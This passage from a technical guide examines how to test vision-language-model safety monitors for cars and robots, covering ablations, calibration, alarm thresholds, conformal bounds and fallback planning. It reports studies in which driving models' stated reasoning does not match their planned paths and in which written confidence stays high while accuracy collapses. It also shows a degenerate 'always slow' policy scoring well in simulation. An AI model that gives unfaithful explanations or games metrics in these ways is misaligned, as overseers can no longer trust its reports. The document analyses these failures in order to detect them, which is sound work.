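| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.502 | 53.7 m | 0 of 1 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.445 | 15.3 m | 16 of 134 | 1 of 12 |

The deterministic image reader is a conventional program that measures distances from the pixels, without access to the simulator's internal state. Its error of 9 cm shows that the pictures contained the necessary information and that the test software delivered it. But the reader relies on how this simulator draws vehicles, so its result doesn't suggest that distance is easy to read from a real camera.

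Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 could tell near from far but could not estimate distance. This supports recording distance as a coarse category, and the researchers later combined the two models into a narrower hazard alarm with no control over steering. Ministral's smaller distance error makes it look better than it was, because it called nearly every vehicle close. It correctly classified 99.5% of close vehicles but only 7.4% of the others.

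Driving results can be misleading, as the crash column shows. The model with nearly perfect readings crashed twice, while four models with poor readings crashed once each.

### Why always slowing scored well

Qwen3.5 crashed only once because it chose "slow" on 308 of its 310 decisions. In highway-env, a policy that always slows does very well. Each policy here drove 32 times:

| Policy | Average distance | Runs with a crash |
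|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 514 m | 3.1% |
| Scripted controller with exact positions | 445 m | 37.5% |
| Random actions | 339 m | 78.1% |
| Always straight | 146 m | 100% |

The simulator has no command for a complete stop. A car that always slows still averages about 20 m/s, so it keeps moving forward and has more time to avoid the traffic ahead. On a real motorway, a car that kept slowing would eventually stop in a live lane.

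The comparison with the scripted controller is also weaker than it sounds. De Curtò and colleagues call that controller a weak reference because it causes collisions by continuing straight at high speed. The result shows that caution alone can produce a low crash rate in this simulator, not that driving is safer without information about the scene.

The same problem could affect a test of the example car. If "unusual" makes the car slow down, a monitor that always returns "unusual" might reduce collisions in simulation without using the camera images. A team can check for this by also running the complete loop with a constant "unusual", a constant "normal", and records drawn at random in the same proportions as the model's. The test is evidence that the camera helped only if the car does better with the model's records than with all three substitutes.

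### A better controller does not fill the gap

De Curtò and colleagues tested whether a capable controller could make up for a weak model, using a simulated rover with a forward camera. Gemma 4 gave one of five instructions every second. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out the first, turned the instruction into steering and speed five times a second. The rover drove through the same 25 simulated worlds with each source of instructions.

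| Source of instructions | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| None, controller alone | 23 of 25 |
| Correct instructions from the simulator | 23 of 25 |
| Random | 14 of 25 |
| Gemma 4 | 8 of 25 |
| Gemma 4 with a mirrored image | 8 of 25 |
| Gemma 4 with a grey image | 0 of 25 |

The model's instructions made the rover reach 15 fewer goals, mostly because the model output "stop" on 81.6% of steps. They didn't make the rover any safer, because none of these six arrangements led to a collision. The controller received the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator and would have avoided them anyway. A constant "left" instruction reached the goal in 24 of the 25 worlds, so reaching the goal isn't evidence of vision either.

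The model's caution helped somewhat when the researchers removed the obstacle positions. With the controller alone, the rover then collided in 31 of 32 runs. With Gemma 4 controlling both speed and direction, it collided in 11 but never reached the goal, and the model output "stop" on 87% of steps. When the model controlled only direction, all 32 runs ended in a collision. The researchers call the rover test exploratory, partly because their files lacked the exact version of the model.

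### How far the results carry over

Most of the evidence from this procedure comes from simulated overhead views, which look very different from images from a car's front camera. The models that wrote structured records were also small, and the larger Qwen model did respond to distance when it chose actions directly. The results are a good reason to test a monitor this way, but they don't predict how a current large model would perform on real roads.

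The prompt matters as much as the model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave its most common action on 37% of queries with the basic prompt. Adding worked examples raised that to 96%. A prompt warning that earlier controllers had failed by repeating one action raised it to 93%, although such a warning would be meant to reduce repetition. Some other prompts made models vary their answers more, but that variation can be random, so it doesn't prove that the answers depend on the scene. A pass therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and settings that the engineers tested.

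He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, applied similar changes to the front-camera images given to a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path. They replaced the image with noise, removed it, blurred it and shuffled its parts. How much the model seemed to depend on the image differed between tests that compared its path with a recorded drive and tests that let it drive in a simulator.

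One likely reason is that the model also receives the car's speed and its motion over the last 3 seconds. Recent motion often predicts the next few seconds well enough to hide the model's failure to use the scene. A monitor that receives its own previous record could similarly copy the old values, so engineers should also run the tests without that input.

### Images, text or both

A robot's safety monitor often receives an instruction as well as an image, and the instruction may reveal the hazard. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that judges whether a robot arm should carry out its next step. The model returns a risk score, a decision to allow or refuse, and a short reason. The scenes come in pairs that need nearly the same movement but differ in danger, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a stove.

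The researchers ran two judges with the image, the text or both. The balanced accuracies follow from their figures:

| Judge | Input | Dangerous steps caught | Safe steps refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% | 0.86 |
| | Text only | 100% | 30.4% | 0.85 |
| | Image only | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% | 0.85 |
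| | Text only | 91.6% | 25.0% | 0.83 |
| | Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% | 0.56 |

In Chen and colleagues' test, adding the image cut the judges' false alarms by about half, but the judges also missed more hazards, so balanced accuracy rose by only one or two points. They conclude that the judge relies on both inputs, with the text helping it catch hazards and the image reducing false alarms. However, the same pattern could appear if any image made a judge less likely to flag a hazard. Repeating the test with a picture from an unrelated scene would separate these explanations. If false alarms fell just as much, the content of the image wasn't the cause.

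The poor image-only results are also hard to interpret. A picture of a power bank near a stove doesn't show where the robot is about to put it, so even a judge with perfect vision would have to guess.

Averages across categories can hide a constant answer in one of them. With both inputs, Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical and fire hazard but allowed every step in the property category, whether hazardous or safe. For example, it allowed the robot to throw away valuables, with a risk score of 0.10, because it classified the act as harmless.

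The example car's prompt is the same for every frame, so running it without an image shows the model's default record. If a field almost always has its default value on real images, including those where it should differ, the model is probably not using the part of the scene that the field describes.

### When the explanation and the plan disagree

Some designs ask the model to explain its answer, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model understood the scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving when the model writes it, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Faithful reasoning should change along with the plan when something important in the scene changes.

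To test this, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to insert hazards into 66 driving scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles coming the wrong way. Each hazard should have changed both the model's reasoning and its planned path. The last column requires the path to respond because of the hazard that the reasoning identified:

| Planner | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, and for the same reason |
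|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B, an NVIDIA driving model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained for accurate paths generated a statement that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo generated a statement that it would yield but steered without braking.

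The best planner's reasoning responded in 12 scenes and its path in 21, but the two matched in only 5. If the two responses were independent, they would coincide in about 4 scenes (12 × 21/66). Foutter and colleagues report that their training improved the matched response by a factor of 1.6 over Alpamayo, but that means 5 scenes instead of 3.

The low rates may partly reflect the artificial images, which none of the planners had seen in training. Gemini both drew the hazards and judged the responses to them, and nobody simulated what would happen if the car followed the planned paths. The researchers treat the figures as an indication of direction only.

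Their comparison on 200 ordinary scenes supports the same concern. Further training to reduce path errors often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Better driving is therefore weak evidence of better explanations.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand, along with the planned paths. An explanation counted as reliable if it was true to the scene, safe to follow and logically coherent. Fifty failed, 43 of them at least partly because they misdescribed the scene. In one, the car was to keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Explanations that mentioned lane keeping were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for those that mentioned lane changes.

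Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the planned path, so 74 of the original 150, just under half, were both reliable and consistent with the plan. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to everyday driving. One person labelled most of the pairs.

Disagreement was still a useful warning. Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe, and 7 of those were among the 26 that didn't match their explanation.

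However, Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, a set of driving tests in which altering Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed its actions. The two findings are compatible because written reasoning can influence the car's path without fully determining it.

Yu and colleagues also automated the comparison. A judge model that saw only the path's coordinates often mistook a bend in the road for a lane change. In one case, the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, although the car had moved left within a lane that curved right. Also giving the judge the car's position relative to the lane corrected many of these errors. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, mismatches detected rose from 18 to 21 of 26, and false detections fell from 15 to 4 of 74.

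Used as a safety alarm, that version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Jev also flagged 7 unsafe plans, taking about 0.1 seconds per plan, but it raised 38 false alarms. Both results depend on people first removing the unreliable explanations, which a moving car would need to do automatically.

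## Setting the alarm threshold

The example car's flag can be "normal", "unusual" or "cannot_tell", but it doesn't show how close the decision was. A numerical score would let the designer set an alarm threshold. But many scores barely separate unusual scenes from normal ones, and unusual scenes are so rare that most alarms will be false even with a good score.

### Where a score can come from

The easiest option is a confidence field that the model fills in. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this with clear and degraded versions of 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, reported an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 22% on the darkest images, but its average confidence there was still 0.87. In most conditions, its reported confidence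 distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

The answer's token probabilities worked much better. In most conditions, a right answer had a higher average token probability than a wrong one more than 90% of the time. Some of these figures rest on very few errors, since the model got only one of the clear photographs wrong. Token probabilities failed in the darkest images, where their average fell by only 0.06 even though accuracy dropped sharply. Ferdous therefore recommends a separate check of image quality before the model runs, which would make sense for a car driven at night.

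Training a model to write better-calibrated confidence may not connect that confidence to the steps that led to its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this by varying the description and reasoning that came before a model's confidence score. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the visual confidence score hardly changed in about 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training and 70% to 79% after it. The paper concludes that the training does not fix the disconnect.

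Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to generate a piece of text, not whether the text is true. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), on extracting fields from business documents, points out that a model can copy a text scanner's garbled output and assign the wrong answer a high probability. In a car, a clear picture of a stop sign could likewise lead to a wrong answer with a high probability.

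Constrained decoding can inflate the model's scores. In the earlier example, the model gave "normal" a probability of 0.3, but the mask excluded "unclear" and raised that to 0.75, which is the score the software would collect during generation. *Native Association* (2026) describes a system for reading players' shirt numbers that avoids this by running the finished answer through the model again without the mask. The extra pass takes about 150 ms, or 10% of the generation time. The system then takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each field, which suits very short values but can overstate the probability of longer ones. If "un" has a probability of 0.7 and "usual" then has 1/7, the probability of "unusual" is 0.1, but the geometric mean is 0.32.

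*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) describes how to score every allowed value, including those the model did not choose. The software writes the JSON record itself up to where the value begins, then goes through each allowed value token by token and reads the unmasked probabilities. For the example car, this would give a probability for "picture_or_screen" even when the record contains "normal_mount".

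Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open language models fixed and changed only the prompt used when measuring the token probabilities. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones 57% of the time after a bare question and 76% of the time after the prompt that had produced the answers. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.73. Written confidence reached 70% on the same comparison, which was better than token probability with the bare question but worse with the original prompt. A threshold chosen with one prompt therefore needs checking again after any change to the wording.

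A typed decision model returns probabilities directly. The remaining option is to count votes. If the same model answers "unusual" in four of five queries on one frame, the score is 0.8, and votes from different models work the same way. Agreement between repeated queries shows that the model is consistent, which is weak evidence that it is right. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, MiniCPM-V-4.5 never contradicted itself on identical frames, although it almost ignored the traffic in them.

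### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs. Among records with a score of 0.8 for "unusual", 80% of the scenes should be unusual. Here are invented counts for 1,000 test records:

| Score | Records | Actually unusual | Share unusual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of records: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. Both scores are too high, but they still rank the scenes usefully because records with the higher score are ten times as likely to be unusual.

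A monitor can also be well calibrated but rank records poorly. If 1 record in 1,000 is unusual, a monitor that gives every record a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't separate the unusual records from the rest. Qwen2-VL's written confidence similarly had a low calibration error on most of the photographs because the model nearly always wrote about 0.9 and was nearly always right. A team therefore needs to measure ranking as well as calibration.

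Calibration lets the designer weigh misses against false alarms. Suppose a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F. If the scene is unusual with probability p, staying silent does pM harm on average and raising an alarm does (1 − p)F. Raising the alarm therefore does less harm on average when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, far below the usual default of 0.5.

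A score that is calibrated on a balanced test set, where half the scenes are unusual, won't be calibrated on the road. On the test set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the scene is unusual. If only 1 in 1,000 scenes on the road is unusual, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

A default threshold can also cause a detector to miss many attacks, even when its scores rank attacks well. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) used several systems to detect attacks in network traffic records, all with a threshold of 0.5. One conventional classifier ranked attacks above normal traffic 96% of the time but caught only 63% of them, because many attacks scored below 0.5.

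### The audit of typed decision models

In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng audited 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026, within nine days of Jev's release. They found that Jev's probabilities often rank cases usefully, but their calibration varies by task. In a study of police crash reports, the probabilities implied that 4.8% of the labels applied, while human reviewers found 2.7%. Recalibration on separate data reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

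Average calibration error across tasks can hide much larger errors on individual tests. In a study of AI systems' failures to behave as intended, Jev's calibration error was 0.047 with all the tests pooled, but the median for individual tests was 0.168. High scores didn't rule out mistakes, since Jev's confidence averaged 0.78 when it chose the wrong software tool for a task. Researchers also fitted corrections on a small sample, but these transferred unevenly to new items from the same task.

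Jev's probabilities are also too coarse for rare events. Jev rounds them to two decimal places, and one study found no zero in 2.4 million answers. If Jev gave every record from the example car the minimum of 0.01 for "unusual", the scores would imply 18 unusual records an hour, whereas the true number would be 1.8 if 1 in 1,000 were unusual. The scores also couldn't distinguish a scene with a probability of 0.001 from one with 0.01, although the second would be ten times as likely to need attention.

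The audit found no evidence that the typed interface itself makes answers more accurate. Only five papers compared a typed model with option probabilities from an ordinary language model, so the rest couldn't test this. In the closest comparison, a typed model based on Qwen3-4B ranked cases correctly 97.2% of the time. The same base model, trained to write its answers, reached 95.0% when researchers read its token probabilities. Both had the same calibration error after correction. A team that already has access to token probabilities may therefore gain little from a typed model except speed.

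These findings are early, nearly all of the hosted results concern one version of Jev, and few of the papers involve images. Still, the findings support Kourtis and Xilouris's advice to calibrate a model on each combination of question and options before relying on it.

### Ninety false alarms an hour

The example car receives 1,800 records an hour. The earlier examples assumed that 20 in 1,000 were unusual, but suppose now that 1 in 1,000 is, which is probably closer to ordinary driving. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the monitor raises

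- 1.8 × 0.90 = 1.6 correct alarms an hour
- 1,798.2 × 0.05 = 90 false alarms an hour.

Only 1.8% of the alarms are correct, although the monitor classifies 95% of records correctly. By the rule above, acting on an alarm makes sense only if a miss does more than about 55 times as much harm as a needless intervention. That may be true if the car only eases off the accelerator, but probably not if it stops in a motorway lane.

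The assumed sensitivity and specificity may also be optimistic. This table adds the two-stage monitor that Adejumo and colleagues tested on generated clips, as if its results carried over to individual records:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms an hour | False alarms an hour | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.773 (two-stage monitor) | 0.880 | 1.4 | 216 | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 90 | 1.8% |
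| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 18 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 47% |

Specificity must exceed 0.999 for even half the alarms to be correct. Raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 would barely change the last column because unusual scenes are so rare.

This problem does not show up in tests with many positive cases, such as SAVANT's balanced test set. In the network test by Severo and colleagues, more than half of the traffic records were attacks, and 95% of Jev's alarms were correct when it had one example of each type of traffic. With the same error rates, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct if only 1 record in 1,000 were an attack.

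### Waiting for a second alarm

Acting only after two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. If errors are independent, the probability of two successive false alarms is 0.05², or 0.0025, which gives about 4.5 false alarms an hour instead of 90.

Waiting for a second flagged record delays the alarm by 2 seconds, during which the car travels another 40 m. Suppose a stationary obstacle first becomes recognisable at 80 m. With a 1-second response time, an alarm based on the first record arrives with 60 m left, enough for a 25 m stop on dry asphalt. An alarm that needs the second record arrives with 20 m left, too late to stop. Requiring two flagged records also misses more unusual scenes. If a scene stays in view for two records, the monitor flags at least one of them with a probability of 0.99 but both with a probability of only 0.81, again assuming independent errors.

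Errors on successive frames are rarely independent, because their causes last longer than 2 seconds. A billboard visible from 200 m away appears in about five records, and poor light can last all night. Adejumo and colleagues found that half of the 42 errors in one version of their monitor came from just one of 15 families of scenes, the one with murals on the road. A car approaching such a mural is likely to get the same wrong answer several times.

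The two-alarm rule leaves about 90 × c false alarms an hour, where c is the probability that a record is a false alarm if the previous one was. If errors are independent, c is 0.05 and the rule leaves about 4.5 false alarms an hour. It leaves about 45 if c is 0.5, and 81 if c is 0.9.

Strong dependence also groups false alarms into longer episodes. When c is 0.9, an average run lasts 10 records, so the 90 false alarms form about nine episodes of 20 seconds each. The two-alarm rule eliminates only about one of these episodes. The designer could not tell from a count of false alarms alone whether to expect 90 brief interruptions an hour or nine long ones.

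Dependence also affects test evidence. A thousand consecutive frames of one road provide much less information than a thousand separate scenes. De Curtò and colleagues account for this by resampling whole simulated drives instead of individual frames when they calculate the uncertainty of their results.

### Asking more than one model

A second model might catch the first one's errors, but only if the two fail on different scenes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but 15 random guessers would do about as well on questions with four options.

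*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2 × 0.77)/3), or 0.92, which is an 8% reduction. With three independent forecasters, the reduction would be 42%.

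Choosing the most accurate models doesn't necessarily reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Both papers predate current models, so a team would need to measure how much the errors of its own candidate models overlap.

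The same problem limits the common practice of sending uncertain cases to a stronger model. This worked well in one study in the *Typed Decision Models* audit, where a combination of Jev and a stronger judge scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of the stronger judge alone, which scored 93.1. But in another study, language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, which a score threshold wouldn't have sent to a second model anyway.

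### A vote between two models and two views

De Curtò and colleagues obtained a much better result with a simpler question. Their "guardian" uses Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to check whether there is a hazard ahead in a simulated overhead image and in its mirror image. A close vehicle is close in both views, so all four answers should agree. The guardian reports a hazard if at least two answers are yes.

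They used 16 frames to choose the two models and the threshold, then tested the combination on 272 others:

| Method | Share of frames decided | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 alone, original view | 100% | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.869 |
| At least two of four votes | 100% | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ties left undecided | 82.4% | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Unanimous votes only | 64.7% | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

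The vote corrected 35 of Gemma 4's errors and introduced four new ones, so the four answers weren't always wrong on the same cases. Most of the gain over a single answer came from finding more hazards.

The improvement from leaving ties undecided is less impressive than it looks because, like dropping "cannot_tell" answers, it removes difficult cases from the count. The published rates imply 212 frames with a hazard and 60 without. Of the 48 ties, 45 were hazards and 3 were not. Abstaining therefore removed three false alarms and 45 correct detections from the count but left all nine misses. If another component treated every tie as normal, the complete system would miss 45 more hazards.

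The perfect specificity was measured on only 57 normal frames. Even if those frames were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%, or roughly 90 false alarms an hour for the example car.

The analysis was also post hoc, because De Curtò and colleagues reused answers from the earlier structured-record test, which all six models had failed. They chose the models and the threshold before looking at the other 272 frames, which reduces the risk of a lucky choice, and they got the same pair and threshold every time they repeated the selection with one of the 12 drives left out. The 95% interval for balanced accuracy still runs from 0.895 to 0.990, and all the frames come from one simulator. The result is a good reason to try the method on camera images, where a mirrored view may be harder to use.

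### Combining different kinds of evidence

Combining detectors that use different information can also reduce shared errors. Sentinel, first described in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), monitors a robot policy, a trained model that turns observations into movements. The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first part and plans again, so successive plans overlap. One of its detectors measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences during the run. If the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the total rises quickly.

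A policy can also fail while moving smoothly, for example by placing an object in the wrong spot. To catch such failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and the model outputs "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector flags a failure.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports these results for simulated robots closing a box:

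| Detector | Failed runs caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single image | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, video | 77% | 91% |
| Consistency of plans | 99% | 94% |
| Consistency and GPT-4o video together | 100% | 87% |

When given a single image, GPT-4o raised a false alarm in every successful run, probably because an unfinished task looks like a failure when no progress is visible. The example car's record also comes from one image, which can show that a sign is on a billboard but not whether a vehicle ahead is moving.

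Combining the consistency detector with the video model doesn't always improve accuracy. In the box-closing test, adding the video model raised detection by one percentage point and false alarms by seven, and overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. If the two detectors' false alarms were independent, 86% of successful runs (0.94 × 0.91) would pass without an alarm, close to the 87% that did. Combining the detectors helped much more in simulations where most of the policies failed smoothly. There the consistency detector alone caught only 44% of failures, and the combination caught 93%.

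In a physical test with a robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer a video query, which is acceptable for a stalled robot. The example car would travel 280 m in that time, so it would need a much faster model.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold from examples and guarantees a limit on the error rate, under one important assumption. Higher scores only have to mean "more unusual", so the score doesn't have to be calibrated or even be a probability.

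Suppose engineers collect scores for 99 normal scenes and want a false-alarm rate of at most 5%:

1. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
2. They calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of scores, α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
3. They use the 95th score as the threshold and raise an alarm only for higher scores.

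If a new normal scene arises in the same way as the 99 others, an assumption called exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/100.

A 5% limit still allows 90 false alarms an hour. With 99 scores, the strictest useful limit is 1%, which makes the highest score the threshold and allows 18 false alarms an hour. For a limit of 0.1%, k would be 100, but there is no 100th score, so engineers would need at least 999 normal scenes.

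The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 scenes that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rate is usually between about 2% and 9%, or roughly 36 to 160 false alarms an hour. More calibration scenes would narrow this range.

The scenes have to be separate because 99 consecutive records cover little more than three minutes and 4 km of road, and so give little information about other roads or weather. Agia's consistency detector handles dependence within a run by using one total score per successful run, so its guarantee limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm. The example car could similarly use the highest score from each of 99 hour-long drives. A 5% limit would then mean a false alarm in at most one such drive in 20, but the threshold would be much higher and the monitor would miss more problems.

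None of this limits missed detections. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), researchers set the threshold for a ship hazard detector at the 95% level and tested it on a small set of images. The detector caught every synthetic hazard with about 4% false alarms, but the paper presents this as a small stress test, and the result doesn't guarantee that the detector would catch other hazards. Agia notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would require data from failed runs.

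To limit misses, engineers apply the same method to scores from unusual scenes. With 99 such scores, an alarm that sounds at or above the 10th-lowest would miss at most 10% of new scenes of the same kind. At 1.8 unusual records an hour, collecting 99 records would take 55 hours of driving. If each unusual scene lasts for five records, collecting 99 separate scenes would take 275 hours.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tried to limit misses in this way. Their model sees a simulated camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and judges whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. They set a target of catching 90% of dangerous paths and tested the method on scenarios that they hadn't used for calibration. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

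| Method | Dangerous paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate thresholds for safe and dangerous paths | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Separate thresholds, adjusted using similar scenes | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| The same adjustment, using the model's answer probabilities | 99.2% | 95.6% |

The first three methods show how much detection a threshold can recover and how many false alarms it causes. The adjusted version came close to the target but flagged more than half of the safe paths. The example car would sound an alarm on about every second record.

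The second and third methods use a score from a small classifier that Marques and colleagues trained on the model's internal state. When they used the model's answer probabilities instead, the monitor flagged nearly everything. Conformal prediction can set a threshold for a poor score, but it can't improve how well the score separates safe paths from dangerous ones.

The guarantee is also fragile. In the second row, separate thresholds should in theory have caught at least 90% of dangerous paths, but they caught 77.5%. The likely reason is that the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration, so the scores weren't exchangeable, even though all the scenarios came from the same three families: sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls.

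The monitor is mainly meant to detect scenes that nobody anticipated, and these are likely to differ even more. Engineers can use a sample of 99 billboards showing stop signs to set a threshold that limits misses for similar billboards, but that sample can't limit misses for the first truck carrying traffic lights. The truck's score could fall anywhere, including below every threshold they would consider.

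## Connecting the record to the controller

An alarm is useful only if the car can still act on it. By the time a record arrives, the example car has travelled 20 m since the camera took the picture, and the best manoeuvre may no longer be possible. When a record sets limits instead of raising an alarm, every command the safety controller approves over the next 2 seconds depends on that record being true.

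### A fast detector and a slow judge

AESOP, the system that Sinha and colleagues tested on drones, divides the monitoring between two models. The fast one never writes a verdict. Before deployment, a small language model converts a text description of each normal observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. During operation, the system embeds the current description and compares it with the stored ones. The simplest score is

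s = −max cos(e, eᵢ),

where e is the current embedding, the eᵢ are the stored ones, and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A scene unlike anything in the store gets a high score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores for normal observations.

After an alarm, the slower language model reasons in text before it chooses between carrying on and one of the prepared manoeuvres.

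The system uses two models because they differ in speed. Finding the objects in an image and embedding their description took 0.053 seconds on the drone's onboard computer. A reasoned answer from GPT-4 over the network took 18.9 seconds on average, during which the example car would travel 378 m.

Sinha and colleagues also found that embeddings could beat generated verdicts on accuracy. These are some of their results on simulated driving scenes with billboard stop signs and traffic lights on trucks:

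| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short verdict from text | 74% | 19% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4V, reasoned verdict from the image | 89% | 10% | 0.90 |
| MPNet, text embeddings | 69% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Mistral, text embeddings | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
| CLIP, image embeddings | 86% | 5% | 0.90 |

This comparison favours the text embeddings because, for those rows, the researchers replaced the object detector's output with correct descriptions from the simulator. With the object detector's own descriptions, the best embedding model reached an accuracy of only about 0.70. Mistral, the most accurate detector, has 7 billion parameters and takes 0.32 seconds to embed a description, while MPNet, with 110 million, takes 0.028 seconds. Mistral is still fast enough for the car, which would travel about 6 m in 0.32 seconds.

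The stored scenes matter as much as the model. When the researchers removed normal footage of the routes where anomalies appeared, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, because CLIP reacted to unfamiliar scenery as well as unfamiliar meaning. Mistral's rate rose to 19%. A car on a new road would have the same problem, since it would have no stored footage of that road.

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a detector that runs 20 times a second. It wrongly flags one frame per second on average, although false alarms tend to come in groups. A car would need a stricter threshold, or it would call the slow model almost continuously.

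### Keeping the fallback possible

The slow model's choice has no value if the machine can no longer carry it out. AESOP therefore plans for the delay with model predictive control. At every step, the planner computes a normal path and a recovery path to each of several prepared regions, such as an empty field or a parking lot. It imposes two constraints on these paths:

1. Every recovery path starts with the same command as the normal path, so at least one recovery path is still available after the drone carries out that command.
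2. The recovery paths are identical to one another for K time steps, where K is the longest time the slow model is assumed to need. The drone can therefore start to recover before it knows which region the model will choose.

After an alarm, the planner keeps the available regions within reach and counts down K. The drone usually slows down while it waits for an answer, because a slower drone can still reach more places. When the answer arrives, the drone either resumes its task or commits to the chosen region.

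The same idea works for the example car. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on dry asphalt, where it needs 25.5 m to stop. The detector raises an alarm 50 m before an obstacle, and the slow model takes 1.5 seconds to answer. If the car holds its speed until the answer arrives, it has 20 m left and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even with full braking. If it slows at 1.2 m/s² while it waits, it is travelling at 18.2 m/s with 21.3 m left, and it can stop in 21.1 m. If the answer is to carry on, the early slowing has reduced its speed by only 1.8 m/s.

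Sinha and colleagues compared three controllers in 500 simulated drone flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random time:

| Controller | Reached the region the model chose |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery paths but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

In one flight, the controller that ignored the delay had two grassy fields within reach when the alarm came. By the time the model chose a field, the drone had moved on to other recovery regions, and it crash-landed outside the safe areas. It is therefore not enough to keep a fallback available when the alarm comes.

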